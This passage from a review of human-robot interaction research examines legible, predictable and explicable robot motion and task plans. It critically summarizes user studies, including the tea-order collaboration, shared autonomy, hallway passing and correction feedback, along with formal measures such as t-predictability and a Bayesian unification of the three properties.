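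Researchers now often stop the video themselves, as in the 90-person follow-up, instead of leaving it to the viewer. Everyone sees the same stretch of motion, so viewers' caution and impatience matter less, but the results depend on which stretches the researchers choose. *Legibot* (2024) tested a mobile service robot with 132 online participants, using clips filmed from the viewpoints of two people the robot might be approaching. One of its hypotheses was that the legible planner would produce more correct guesses in *at least one* clip, which is much easier to satisfy than a claim about the whole motion.

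*A Metric for ToM in HRI* uses a very different measure. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and goals to others. The 86 participants put short videos of a robot into a logical order. The test had good statistical properties, but it measures whether a sequence of actions makes sense as a whole, so a robot could do well on it even if a coworker couldn't tell which cup it was reaching for.

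### Do the formulas agree with people?

Most studies compare a new planner with one alternative, often on a single movement. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, point out that comparing ten methods in pairs would take 45 experiments. They instead collected people's guesses about one set of motions and checked how well ten legibility scores from six papers agreed with those guesses.

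Researchers filmed a Franka Emika robot arm making eight reaches toward three colored objects. They designed the reaches themselves, basing some on examples in earlier papers and making one deliberately confusing. Each of 640 people watched four clips of one reach, which stopped after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the path. After each clip, they guessed the target or chose "no answer". The researchers treated the share of correct guesses for each clip as its true legibility.

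The deliberately confusing reach misled people at first, as did another reach that the team had not intended to be confusing. A third, modeled on legible motions from the literature, became harder to read halfway through. These results suggest that expert judgment about what looks legible is not enough to ensure that people can read a robot's motion.

Wallkotter and colleagues then compared each method's ranking of the clips with the viewers' success. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean unrelated ones. Most correlations were around .5, and Dragan and Srinivasa's score did about as well as the others. The method with the highest correlation uses people's guesses in its calculation, so it is accurate but takes as much work as running the experiment. Among the methods that work without human answers, they recommend one by Bodden and colleagues that uses the angle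 between the hand's direction of movement and the target.

A correlation of .5 probably overstates how well the formulas measure legibility. People guess better when they have seen more of a reach, so any score that rises as the hand travels will correlate with their accuracy to some extent, even if it doesn't distinguish clear paths from confusing ones. Clip length also explains the negative correlations for several methods that subtract points for longer paths. Their scores fell as the clips got longer, while people's guesses improved.

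To test whether the camera angle matters, the team also simulated two reaches among four cubes, cut each one off halfway, and showed them to 102 people from one of three angles. How often people guessed the goal correctly depended on the angle. Most of the formulas don't account for this because they calculate distances in the room, not in the viewer's field of vision. A motion that bends many centimeters toward the viewer may look almost straight to them.

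In this test, Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score correlated negatively with people's success, because the straighter reach scored higher but viewers did better with the other one. There were only two reaches, and the formula ignores the viewing angle, so each reach has a single score. The sign of the correlation therefore depends entirely on which reach scores higher. The result shows that the formula can get a comparison wrong, but not how often it does.

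### Other robots and newer methods

Across robots and methods, the evidence favors legible motion but does not give a stable estimate of how much it helps. Many newer studies compare legible planners with each other rather than with predictable motion. *Through the Clutter*, for example, had the same people judge a new planner and the one by Bodden and colleagues. With few objects on the table, the two planners did about equally well, with no significant difference. People were less certain of the target when the table held 20 objects, so results from two-object scenes may not carry over to crowded ones.

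Not all newer planners have been tested with people. *Through the Clutter* notes that Bied and Chetouani's planner, trained by reinforcement learning, had no user study, and that Faria and colleagues tested theirs only with simulated videos of uncluttered scenes.

A robot's gaze can also reveal its goal. *Examining the legibility of humanoid robot arm movements* (2025) used NICO, a humanoid robot that can both point and look at its target. The researchers stopped its movement toward a touchscreen after 60% or 80% of the path and asked people to predict where it would end. The results supported the hypotheses that combined cues work better than single ones and that gaze takes precedence over pointing. Dragan and Srinivasa had removed gaze from their human videos to isolate the effect of the path. If a robot has eyes, a glance at the target might convey much of what an exaggerated reach does,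 so exaggerating the reach might help less.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* tested legible motion in a robot that people steer while it tries to infer their target and help them reach it. The legible movements made it easier for people to see which target the robot had inferred. Participants handed over control earlier, and their steering effort fell by 27%. This is encouraging evidence from physical interaction, but it doesn't test recognition alone, because participants already knew their own target and only had to check whether the robot had inferred it correctly.

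Other recent work uses computed scores in place of viewers. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses Dragan and Srinivasa's score, with path length as C, to measure how legible its robot's motion is. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* compares planners on a task with two blocks, and one of its two scores is

$$L_d(\xi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\lVert g^- - x_t\rVert^2}{t}$$

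where $x_t$ is the hand's position at step $t$ and $g^-$ is the block it is *not* reaching for. The score rewards distance from the wrong block, especially early on. It has no upper limit, so it favors the kind of extreme exaggeration that made viewers doubt the dot's goal in the trust-region experiment.

A computed score makes it easy to compare hundreds of motions, but it assumes a model of how people infer a robot's goal, which is what a human test is supposed to check. If a planner and its score are based on the same wrong model, the planner's motions will score well even though people have trouble recognizing the goal. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* suggests that this is a real risk, because the formulas matched people's guesses only loosely.

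One way to reduce the risk is to learn the observer model from people. *SLOT-V* (2022) does this with supervised learning, in which a program learns from labeled examples. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, propose learning from the motions that people choose or endorse for a robot, and from the moments when they step in to correct it. Their measure of predictability is

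$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{pred}}=\frac{1}{N}\log p_H(\xi\mid g^*,s)$$

where $p_H$ is the learned model of what people expect, $g^*$ is the robot's goal, $s$ is the situation and $N$ is the number of steps in the motion. Nobody has to write down a cost function for the observer, which would help with a robot like HERB. The proposal still needs testing, and Pagliarani and colleagues warn that such estimates are only proxies that depend on whose expectations went into the data. They recommend checking them in new situations against people's own reports of surprise, how accurately they anticipate the robot, and how often they intervene.

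## Does legible motion improve joint work?

When a person's next move depends on what a robot is about to do, legible motion usually lets them start sooner. It seldom makes the whole task faster, and in one experiment it made the task slower. People often prefer working with a legible robot, though they don't reliably feel safer or more comfortable.

### Filling tea orders with a robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) reports the tea counter experiment. Eighteen people, only five of whom had a technical background, filled orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a colored cup, and the person gathered ingredients from bins of the same color.

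Each round had four orders. People knew that the robot would take the two front cups first and then the two back ones, so they had to work out its goal only on the first and third orders. On the first, the cups stood well apart. The third order was the main test because the cups were farther from the robot and closer together, which made direct reaches to either one begin in much the same way.

After a practice round, each participant worked with all three types of robot motion: functional, predictable and legible. The researchers balanced the order across participants and described the types only as three "programs", so that nobody would look specifically for differences in movement.

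Coordination time is the time from when the robot starts moving until the person correctly infers its goal. Dragan and colleagues stopped timing when the person named the right color aloud or reached for the right ingredients. On the ambiguous order, coordination time was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 people were quicker with it. Coordination took much longer with functional motion than with either. On the first order, where the cups were far apart, legible and predictable motion worked equally well.

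One participant noticed that the robot took the cups in the same order every round. By his third round, he inferred the goal almost immediately, even though the robot was using functional motion. Knowing the order helped him in the same way that legible motion helped the others.

### Starting sooner without finishing sooner

People started sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but they did not finish significantly sooner. Total task time, measured until the last ingredient touched the tray, was only slightly shorter on average (p = .27). Video recordings showed that some people who had started early hesitated and looked back at the robot to check their guess.

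Legible motion may still have saved a little time. Fifteen of the 18 people finished sooner with it, and a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur less than 1% of the time if the type of motion made no difference. The published test was probably less sensitive than it could have been. Its degrees of freedom (2 and 51) fit an analysis that treats the 54 trials as coming from 54 different people, which counts differences in how fast people work as noise.

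Even if people had clearly saved time, the orders would not have been finished much sooner, because the robot took longer over its part than the people did. Someone who gathered the tea two seconds earlier would have spent those two seconds waiting for the cup.

Every reach lasted the same time, so that differences in duration would not distort the comparison between path shapes. But the legible path is longer, so the hand had to move faster along it. A robot already moving as fast as it safely can would need extra time for the longer path, and the person might lose part of the 33% gain.

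The functional planner builds a path from randomly sampled arm positions, so it produces a different path each time. Dragan and colleagues generated a small set of paths for each reach and used the one with the lowest legibility score. The large gap between functional and predictable motion therefore shows how badly functional motion can mislead people, and the typical gap may be smaller. Selecting paths this way does not affect the 33% difference between legible and predictable motion.

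The practice round may have put legible motion at a disadvantage. The robot moved predictably during practice, which set people's expectations before the comparison began.

### Why the legible reach seemed normal

Twelve of the 18 people preferred the legible program. Legible motion also scored higher than predictable motion on a measure combining people's choices of the fastest, easiest and preferred program (p < .01). In the detailed ratings, people rated functional motion significantly lower on every scale, including trust, comfort and *fluency* (how smoothly the team worked together), but none of the differences between legible and predictable motion was significant.

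People found the robot's goal somewhat easier to predict when its motion was legible, with an average rating of 6.61 against 6 for predictable motion. But legible motion did not make them think that the robot was reasoning more about them. They gave both programs nearly the same rating (5.27 and 5.11) for whether the robot could reason about how to make its goal easier to predict. People could benefit from the clearer reach without forming a more elaborate picture of the robot, as one-sided modeling requires.

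People tended to rate the legible reach as both clearer and closer to what they expected. Dragan and colleagues had anticipated the first result, but had thought the predictable reach would be closer to people's expectations. Some people described the legible reach as direct or efficient, while others mistakenly said that the predictable reach had started toward the wrong cup. Dragan and colleagues call this *rationalization*, meaning that people found one movement easier to work with and concluded that it was the one they would have expected.

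The comments about the wrong cup are better evidence for rationalization than the .91 correlation between the legibility and predictability ratings. The correlation covers all three kinds of motion, and functional motion scored low on both scales. That alone would produce a high correlation, even if people had found the legible reach slightly less expected than the predictable one.

In an online follow-up, 16 people watched a reach from the practice round, considered what they would expect in the ambiguous order, and chose between videos of the predictable and legible reaches. They no longer had to infer a goal, and they picked the predictable reach about 70% of the time (p = .0251). This fits the idea that the joint task had changed people's judgments, but the evidence is weak. The p-value matches a one-sided test on 22 of 32 choices, so each person probably chose twice and the test treated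 both choices as independent. A two-sided test would give p ≈ .05.

If people do rationalize, a questionnaire after a joint task is a poor way to find out what they expected beforehand, because their answers will partly reflect how well the task went.

### Clearer motion can take longer

Legible motion has a drawback when a robot has a speed limit, which did not show up at the tea counter because the durations were equal. *Legible Shared Autonomy*, which studies a robot that helps people steer toward a target it has inferred, measured this drawback on a real arm after a first experiment in simulation.

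In the simulation, 20 people guided a dot toward one of two goals that lay in almost the same direction. The researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which goal the robot had inferred. With efficient assistance, people were right 54% of the time, about the same as guessing. With moderate legibility they were right 96% of the time, and with strong legibility, 99%.

People found the robot's behavior more intuitive in the strong setting than in the moderate one (8.35 versus 6.70 out of 10), but they rated the collaboration about the same (6.95 versus 7.00). Some thought the robot was too assertive.

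Fifteen people then steered a real robot arm toward one of two small boxes 8 cm apart. With legible assistance, their collaboration ratings rose from 5.28 to 8.17, but the average trial took 12% longer (11.13 seconds instead of 9.91). The test statistic for this difference was zero, which means no participant was faster on average with legible assistance. The arm could move at only 5 cm per second, so it could not speed up to make up for the longer path.

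The 27% fall in steering effort also somewhat overstates the benefit, because effort was averaged over the length of each trial and the legible trials were longer. Multiplying average effort by average duration gives a total about 18% lower. That is still useful for the intended users, people with motor impairments, who may care more about effort than about one extra second.

The experiments did not test cases where the robot was confident about the wrong target. *Legible Shared Autonomy* acknowledges that clear, forceful assistance could then make the mistake harder to ignore. People might notice the error sooner, but they would also have to push against stronger assistance.

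### When clearer motion prevents a collision

A longer path does not have to slow a team down if it prevents a worse delay. In *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (Yang and Mavrogiannis, 2025), 24 people each carried a lightweight stick with a wheeled robot. Each pair had to agree, without speaking, whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right.

The robot estimated the probability that its partner would assign to each side, given how both of them were moving. It then calculated the *entropy* of that estimate, a standard measure of uncertainty:

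$$H=-P(\text{left})\log P(\text{left})-P(\text{right})\log P(\text{right})$$

Entropy is highest when the two sides are equally likely and falls to zero when one is certain. The robot chose movements that lowered the entropy while making progress and avoiding the obstacle. This differs slightly from conveying a fixed goal, because the robot had no preferred side and could use any movement that made clear which side to take.

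Pairs took wider paths with this robot than with an otherwise identical one that ignored entropy, but their successful trials took about as long on average (28.5 and 28.9 seconds). Yang and Mavrogiannis call the similar times a coincidence, since the robot that ignored entropy tended to slow almost to a stop near the obstacle.

The bigger difference was in how often pairs succeeded. They completed 71 of 72 trials with the entropy-reducing robot, compared with 64 with the plain robot, which often drove straight ahead and then tried to pass the obstacle on the opposite side from its partner. A third robot, which followed paths learned from human demonstrations, would have looked best on completion time alone, at 25 seconds in successful trials, but pairs completed only 37 trials with it.

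People also rated the entropy-reducing robot as more fluent than the plain one (5.73 vs. 4.64 out of 7, p = .002), more competent, and less uncomfortable to work with. Although they could infer something about the route from the robot's movements, several participants said they did not know how to communicate with it or whether it understood what they were trying to convey.

Recognizing the robot's goal early can directly shorten a joint task when the task can't finish until the person acts. *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* (Busch, Grizou and colleagues, 2017) tested this kind of task with 30 people and a humanoid robot. As Grizou describes it, the robot reached for a button, and the person pressed a button of the same color once they felt sure which one the robot would press. The researchers rewarded the robot for completing the joint task quickly and successfully.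 They gave it no formula for legibility, but its movements became legible through trial and error.

This suggests legible motion did save time in the button task. The person had only one button to press, so an earlier guess could shorten the task. At the tea counter, people still had to collect several ingredients and wait for a slower partner.

### What a walker needs to know

A robot may convey its goal clearly without telling the person what they need to know. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* tests this in a hallway 2 meters wide. Forty-five people walked back and forth placing stickers at each end while a robot repeatedly came toward them. They could easily tell that it was heading for the far end, but they didn't know which side it would pass on.

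The researchers compared five versions of the robot:

- The **goal-based** robot signaled which end of the hallway it was heading for.
- The **fixed-side** robot signaled a passing side that the researchers had assigned at random for that encounter.
- The **adaptive-side** robot predicted which side the walker would take and signaled the other.
- The **social momentum** robot reinforced whichever way of passing was already emerging from both parties' movements.
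- The **plain** robot moved efficiently and avoided collisions without signaling anything.

The table gives the average results, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 9. "Time to spare" is how long before their closest approach the robot and walker settled on courses that would keep them at least 0.8 meters apart.

| Robot | Time to spare (s) | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 1.63 | 5.75 | 2.52 |
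| Adaptive-side | 1.16 | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed-side | 1.22 | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| Plain | 0.28 | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Goal-based | 0.08 | 4.62 | 3.09 |

All three robots that signaled a side did better than the plain robot on time to spare, and people accelerated less when walking past them, which indicates smoother walking. The goal-based robot did no better than the plain one on any of these measures. In a straight corridor, the efficient path to one end is already the most legible one, so emphasizing the destination gave walkers no useful information.

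Time to spare depends on both parties' courses, not only on how soon the walker understands the robot. A robot that swerves early increases it even if the walker never notices. The robots that signaled a side also did a larger share of the collision avoidance, so some of their advantage may come from getting out of the way rather than from being understood sooner.

The fixed-side robot offers the cleanest comparison because it did not adjust its choice to suit the walker. People walked more smoothly past it than past the plain robot, but they rated only the two robots that adapted to them as more competent. A clear signal seems to have helped people walk, but they probably liked the other two robots more because those robots accommodated them.

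The questionnaire also asked whether people could quickly and accurately tell where the robot wanted to go. Their answers did not differ significantly between the five robots. The question may not have suited the hallway, where everyone knew the destination and the uncertainty was about which side to pass on.

### Walkers who are not paying attention

Legible motion might not help someone who isn't watching. In a second hallway experiment, 45 other people listened to a recorded passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone while they walked. They reported about twice as much mental demand as the undistracted walkers (8.58 versus 4.14 on a 21-point scale) and walked more slowly.

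The experiment compared the plain robot with the two adaptive ones. Time to spare was 2.35 seconds with the social momentum robot, 1.78 with the adaptive-side robot and 0.81 with the plain one. Walkers also accelerated significantly less beside the social momentum robot than beside the plain one. They accelerated less beside the adaptive-side robot too, but that difference was not significant.

Without distraction, people rated both adaptive robots as more competent than the plain one and found the adaptive-side robot less mentally demanding. With distraction, none of the differences in ratings was significant.

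The results are good evidence that the robot's behavior helps distracted people, and much weaker evidence that its legibility is the reason. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* suggests something close to the idea that distracted people still read the robot's motion without being aware of it. But a robot that moves aside early also leaves a clear path for a walker who never looks up from the phone. That would produce more time to spare and smoother walking even if the walker inferred nothing from the motion.

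The robot's speed matters too. It moved at no more than 0.33 meters per second, about a third of the walkers' pace, so a distracted person had more time to notice it than if it had moved at walking speed.

### When people don't act on an early signal

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that legible motion leads people to correct a robot earlier, even though it seems ideal for supervision because it can help a person recognize a wrong goal early. Sixty people watched a robot arm place colored shapes into matching holes and guided it by hand when they thought it was making a mistake.

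Each person supervised 64 placements by a robot that moved in a legible, predictable or deliberately confusing way. Left alone, the robot would have succeeded in either 75% or 25% of the placements. This gave six combinations, with ten people in each.

Legible motion did not lead to significantly earlier corrections or better judgments about when to correct. Among people supervising the more competent robot, the average correction came after 13.6 seconds with legible motion and 13.5 seconds with predictable motion. The robot's record of success had a larger effect. People failed to correct 11% of the less competent robot's mistakes, compared with 3% of the more competent robot's. People also interrupted the more competent robot more often when it was about to succeed.

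One likely reason is that when the less competent robot moved legibly or predictably, people usually let it cover more than 95% of its path before stepping in. An early clue about the robot's goal is of little use to someone who plans to wait until the last moment. Wang and colleagues suggest that people gave the less competent robot the benefit of the doubt and held the more competent one to a higher standard.

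The type of mistake may also have mattered. In half of the planned failures, the robot headed for a spot on the workbench near the correct hole. Exaggerated motion can help people tell one hole from another, but it may do little to show that a shape will land just beside the right one.

Legible motion had a possible drawback. People who pushed harder on the robot generally made more precise corrections, but this link was weaker when the less competent robot moved legibly than when it moved predictably (p = .0075). A robot that treats a firm push as a sign of a careful correction would then learn less reliably. This result is tentative because the analysis treated repeated corrections by the same person as independent. With only ten people per combination, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit of legible motion.

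### Comfort and trust

In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users*, Howell, Kolb and colleagues (2023) tested whether people relax around a robot once they can tell where it is going. The 40 participants had no real experience of working with robots. Each person screwed nuts onto bolts while a robot arm removed blocks from the same table. Some saw the arm go straight to its block, and others saw it line up with the block's column first, which the researchers considered more legible.

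Legibility made no significant difference to people's comfort (p = .57), but they were less comfortable when the arm entered the space where they were using their hands (p = .0001).

In the early rounds, people paused more when the legible motion was slow than when it was fast, but speed made no such difference with predictable motion. Howell and colleagues suspect that slow legible motion confused people, who stopped to work out what the robot was doing. They designed the legible paths by hand and did not check whether people recognized the target sooner, so the results may reflect those particular paths more than legibility itself. People also needed to know the robot's target less than they did at the tea counter, because a screen told them which bolt to work on.

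The next table compares legible motion with predictable or plain motion across these experiments. A dash marks an experiment with no direct comparison.

| Task | Recognition or coordination | Time to finish | Effort or workload | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea orders | 33% faster recognition | No significant difference | – | No significant difference |
| Steering an arm | – | 12% longer | 27% less steering effort | – |
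| Carrying a stick | More successful trials | No significant difference | – | Less discomfort |
| Hallway, attentive (adaptive-side robot) | Earlier clearance | – | Less mental demand | No significant difference |
| Hallway, distracted (adaptive-side robot) | Earlier clearance | – | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Correcting an arm | No evidence of earlier corrections | – | – | – |
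| Sharing a table | – | – | – | No significant difference |

The most common benefit of legible motion is better coordination, which appears when people were unsure about something they needed to know to make their next move. There is also evidence from two quite different tasks that legible motion reduces effort, although the effect disappeared in the hallway task when walkers were distracted. None of the experiments that timed a whole task found that it was completed significantly faster with legible motion than with predictable or plain motion.

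People were more comfortable with the legible robot only when carrying the stick, a task in which the plain robot sometimes steered its partner into a collision. They may have been more comfortable because there were fewer collisions, more than because the robot was easier to read. The evidence that legible motion increases trust is even weaker. At the tea counter, people trusted the robot less when it moved functionally, but they did not trust it significantly more when it moved legibly than predictably.

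## How can a whole plan be made easy to anticipate?

At the tea counter, people only had to work out which cup the robot was reaching for. When a robot has a longer job, such as tidying a kitchen, a person can know the goal and still not know which part the robot will do next, so they may get in its way or duplicate work. Roboticists call choosing actions and their order *task planning*. A task plan is a sequence of separate actions, such as picking up a plate and putting it in the dishwasher, and a motion planner then works out the movements for each.

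A planner can improve a reach with small adjustments, such as swinging the hand 1 centimeter wider. It can't adjust a task plan this way, because no plan lies halfway between washing the cups first and washing the plates first. It has to compare whole sequences instead, and a robot with ten errands can run them in about 3.6 million different orders.

An observer may not know the robot's goal, or may know the goal but not the order of the steps. They may also be unsure what the robot can do, such as whether it can lift a full pan.

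### What the words mean for plans

| Property | What the observer starts with | What the plan should do |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | A list of possible goals | Reveal the goal early |
| t-predictability | The goal | Reveal the remaining actions after the first t |
| Explicability | Beliefs about the robot | Stay close to a plan they would expect |

Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced t-predictability in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* and illustrated it with a household robot that helps you cook. When the robot picks up a knife, legible behavior helps you infer that it will slice vegetables. If you already know that, t-predictable behavior helps you infer the order in which it will slice them.

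Explicability matters even when the observer already knows the robot's goal. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, describe a robot whose job is to darken a room. It could adjust the blinds, switch off the lights or break the light bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs might be the plan that takes the least effort, but a person who didn't know about the trouble would be baffled.

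Authors use "legibility" and "predictability" inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues write that Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility is analogous to their own "predictability", by which they mean how easily a person can tell which subtask comes next. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, have the observer predict only the next action or state. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) scores the opening of a plan by how few completions the observer considers possible, while Fisac and colleagues use the probability of the completion the robot will carry out. The two measures can differ a lot. If an opening leaves two possible endings, counting gives it the same score whether the two are equally likely or one is almost certain.

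### Choosing a first step that gives away the rest

Write a plan as a list of actions $a_1,\dots,a_T$, with $S$ for the starting situation and $G$ for the goal. Its t-predictability is the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first t actions correctly infers all the others:

$$\mathcal{P}_t=P(a_{t+1},\dots,a_T\mid S,G,a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

Fisac and colleagues assume that the observer expects the robot to be roughly efficient, with cheaper plans exponentially more likely, much as Dragan and Srinivasa do for motion. This gives

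$$\mathcal{P}_t=\frac{\exp(-\beta\,c(\text{rest of the plan}))}{\sum_{r}\exp(-\beta\,c(r))}$$

where $c$ is cost, the sum covers every way $r$ of finishing the task from that point, and $\beta$ is larger when the observer expects more efficiency. (It has nothing to do with the limit β of the trust region.) When t is 0, the observer has seen nothing, and the most predictable plan is simply the cheapest.

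Suppose the kitchen robot can start with the sink (A) or the table (B), and has two ways to finish after either one. Counting the first job, the plans that start at A cost 10 and 10.2, and the plans that start at B cost 11 and 14. The cost of the first job cancels out, because both endings share it. With β = 1, the probability of the cheaper ending is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.2}}=0.55\ \text{after A},\qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-3}}=0.95\ \text{after B}$$

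A person who sees the robot start at A has little better than a 50% chance of guessing the rest of its plan. The 1-predictable planner starts at B instead, which raises the plan's cost by 10% but lets the person be nearly sure of the rest.

Before the robot acts, the most efficient plan is easier to guess. It has a probability of 0.45 among all four plans, while the more efficient plan through B has only 0.17. The robot therefore has to know when its partner will need to make a prediction.

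Unlike a legible planner, which has a fixed goal to convey, a t-predictable planner can choose what it conveys. It looks for a plan whose first actions make the rest easy to guess.

The formula doesn't limit a plan's cost. If the kitchen robot had another possible start, C, with plans costing 30 and 40, the lower-cost ending would have a probability above 0.9999. The planner would choose C over B, even though the plan would cost nearly three times as much. Dragan and Srinivasa added a trust region because of a similar problem with runaway exaggeration. In their experiments, Fisac and colleagues had robots visit only five or six targets, once each, so no plan could become very wasteful. They expect a weighted combination of several values of t to work best in practice.

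The sum in the formula is also hard to compute, because the number of endings grows so fast. A robot that has visited one of ten targets can visit the other nine in 362,880 orders. Fisac and colleagues sum over only the few most efficient endings, since inefficient ones add almost nothing. With two endings, their planner chose the same plan as the exact calculation in 242 of 270 random layouts for t = 1, and in 263 for t = 2. Where the choices differed, the approximate choice was on average 99% as predictable as the best.

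A t-predictable robot choosing between two passages would take the narrower one, because there are fewer good ways to move through it.

### Can people fill in the rest of the plan?

Fisac and colleagues tested their planner online with 200 people, after excluding 42 others who had failed attention checks. Each person watched a robot visit zero, one or two targets, then clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected the robot to visit them. Everyone saw three robots, which planned with t = 0, 1 and 2.

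People predicted the order of the remaining targets most accurately when the robot's t matched the number of targets they had seen it visit. Before seeing any visits, they were most accurate with the efficient robot, and after one, they were most accurate with the 1-predictable robot. After two, they were more accurate with either t-predictable robot than with the efficient one, but the 2-predictable robot's advantage over the 1-predictable robot was not significant (p = .56). People who saw the efficient robot visit two targets were not significantly more accurate than people who saw it visit one, although they had fewer targets left to put in order.

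The model's probabilities correlated strongly with people's actual success (r = .87), well above the correlations of about .5 that Wallkotter and colleagues found for legibility formulas. As in their study, part of the match arises simply because people guess better when they have seen more. With five targets, there are 120 possible orders at the start and only 6 after two visits.

The benefit will also be smaller in ordinary layouts, because the researchers kept only layouts in which the three planners chose different plans, then used the ones where the model predicted the largest gains. In roughly a third of the 270 random layouts, at least two of the planners chose the same plan.

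Many people disliked the 2-predictable robot's odd first moves. Those who had seen two targets liked it no better than the 1-predictable robot, and one person who had seen fewer targets wrote, "I want to beat this robot against a wall." The efficient robot did not seem efficient either. Someone who had seen part of its route compared the robot to "a dysfunctional computer".

The team then ran an in-person study with 14 people. A mobile robot drove to five "power sources" projected on the floor. Each participant used a phone to steer a small toy robot, which had to jam the sensors at the third, fourth and fifth sources before the larger robot got there. Participants completed more rounds successfully with the 1-predictable robot than with the efficient one (p < .001), and they jammed the sensors in the right order more often (p < .01). Twelve of the 14 preferred to work with the 1-predictable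 robot.

The task favored a predictable robot, because nobody could succeed without anticipating what the robot would do. At the tea counter, where people had to wait for a slow partner anyway, knowing the robot's goal early made much less difference. Including some layouts in which online participants had guessed the efficient robot's plan more accurately made the comparison fairer.

The online participants had first practiced finding the quickest route through the targets themselves. This gave them a simple model of the robots before they saw them: a robot had to visit every target and would try to keep the route short. They did not need to know that the robot was planning around their guesses. This fits the weak form of the substitution claim, since the 1-predictable robot made a simple model more useful but did not remove the need for one.

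### Learning which plans make sense to people

Zhang and colleagues don't assume a formula for what people expect. Their robot looks for the plan $\pi$ that minimizes

$$\text{cost}(\pi)+\alpha\cdot\text{dist}(\pi,\pi_H)$$

where $\pi_H$ is the plan that the person expects and $\alpha$ sets how much the difference matters. The robot can't observe $\pi_H$, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the distance from labels. A person who knows the goal goes through a plan one action at a time and names the subtask that each action seems to serve, or leaves the label blank if the action makes no sense. The plan's explicability is the share of its actions that have a label. If two actions out of ten are blank, it is 0.8.

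In their example, a rover has to fill a storage area and observe two locations. It picks up a resource close to the storage area, so the person expects it to store the resource next. Instead, it drives off in another direction, which the person can still explain because one of the locations is that way. Then the rover drives straight back, and the person leaves the label blank.

A *conditional random field*, a statistical model for labeling sequences, learns from these examples to predict how people would label new plans. The robot can use the predictions to choose among finished plans or to guide its search while it builds one.

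Zhang and colleagues first tested this in a simulated world, where a rover had hidden goals that made it take detours an observer could not explain. A fixed rule supplied the labels instead of people, so the test measured whether the system could learn a labeling scheme, but not whether it could learn a human one. The predicted scores were imprecise, generally between 50% and 150% of the true ones, but the plans they were used to choose from 20 candidates were significantly more explicable than randomly picked ones in almost every condition. When the planner also used predicted scores to build plans, the plans averaged 24.6 steps instead of 23.1.

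In the test with people, a robot stacked blocks into towers. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but looked just like the light ones. For a tower of three, the plan that took the least effort might be to leave the heavy block where it was and stack the light ones on top, even if this took more actions. To an observer who didn't know about the weights, the extra actions would look unnecessary.

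Thirteen people labeled videos of explicable plans and of the most efficient plans for eight towers. They could make sense of 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans and 77.8% in the most efficient ones, and on average they rated the plans' comprehensibility 9.65 and 6.92 out of 10 (p < .001). Zhang and colleagues had picked problems in which the most efficient plan was likely to look strange, so the typical difference would be smaller. Participants also only judged the plans, and did not have to predict the robot's next action or work alongside it.

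### A single account of the three properties

The three properties look unrelated partly because researchers defined them under different assumptions. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) derives all three from one model of the observer. The observer has several hypotheses about the robot, which can differ in the goal, abilities or costs they assign to it, and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule after each action. A further hypothesis, $\mathcal{M}^0$, is that all the others are wrong, and it treats every behavior as equally likely. This adds to the calculation the "something else" hypothesis, which Dragan and Srinivasa had handled with a limit on cost.

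If $\tau$ is the behavior so far, explicability is $1-P(\mathcal{M}^0\mid\tau)$, the probability that at least one of the observer's ordinary hypotheses is right. Legibility is the probability the observer assigns to the truth about whatever the robot is meant to convey, such as its goal. Predictability is the probability the observer assigns to the actions the robot will actually take next, averaged over all the hypotheses.

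Sreedharan and colleagues use the example of an office robot that is delivering coffee. The observer thinks it is delivering either coffee or mail. The numbers in the table are illustrative. The observer initially assigns a probability of 0.45 to each delivery and 0.10 to $\mathcal{M}^0$, under which every route has a probability of 0.05.

| Route so far | Probability if coffee | Probability if mail | Explicability | Legibility | Legibility without $\mathcal{M}^0$ |
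|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient for both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Efficient only for coffee | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Huge detour that rules out mail | 0.001 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

A route that suits both deliveries is explicable but not legible, because the observer can make sense of it without knowing which delivery the robot is making. The huge detour is legible only to an observer who cannot doubt the list of goals, so Sreedharan and colleagues conclude that an inexplicable plan is also illegible.

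That conclusion depends on how readily the observer doubts their own hypotheses. If $\mathcal{M}^0$ started at 0.001 instead of 0.10, the legibility of the huge detour would be 0.91. Sreedharan and colleagues did not run a user study, so they offer no evidence about which starting value is realistic.

Predictability can be high even when the other two are low. The office robot can't move up or revisit a square, so a poor route may leave it only one way to continue. The observer then knows what the robot will do next without knowing what it is delivering.

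The older definitions are special cases of this account. Earlier work on legibility gave $\mathcal{M}^0$ zero probability. Work on explicability assumed that the observer had only one ordinary hypothesis about the robot, and Fisac and colleagues assumed that this hypothesis was correct.

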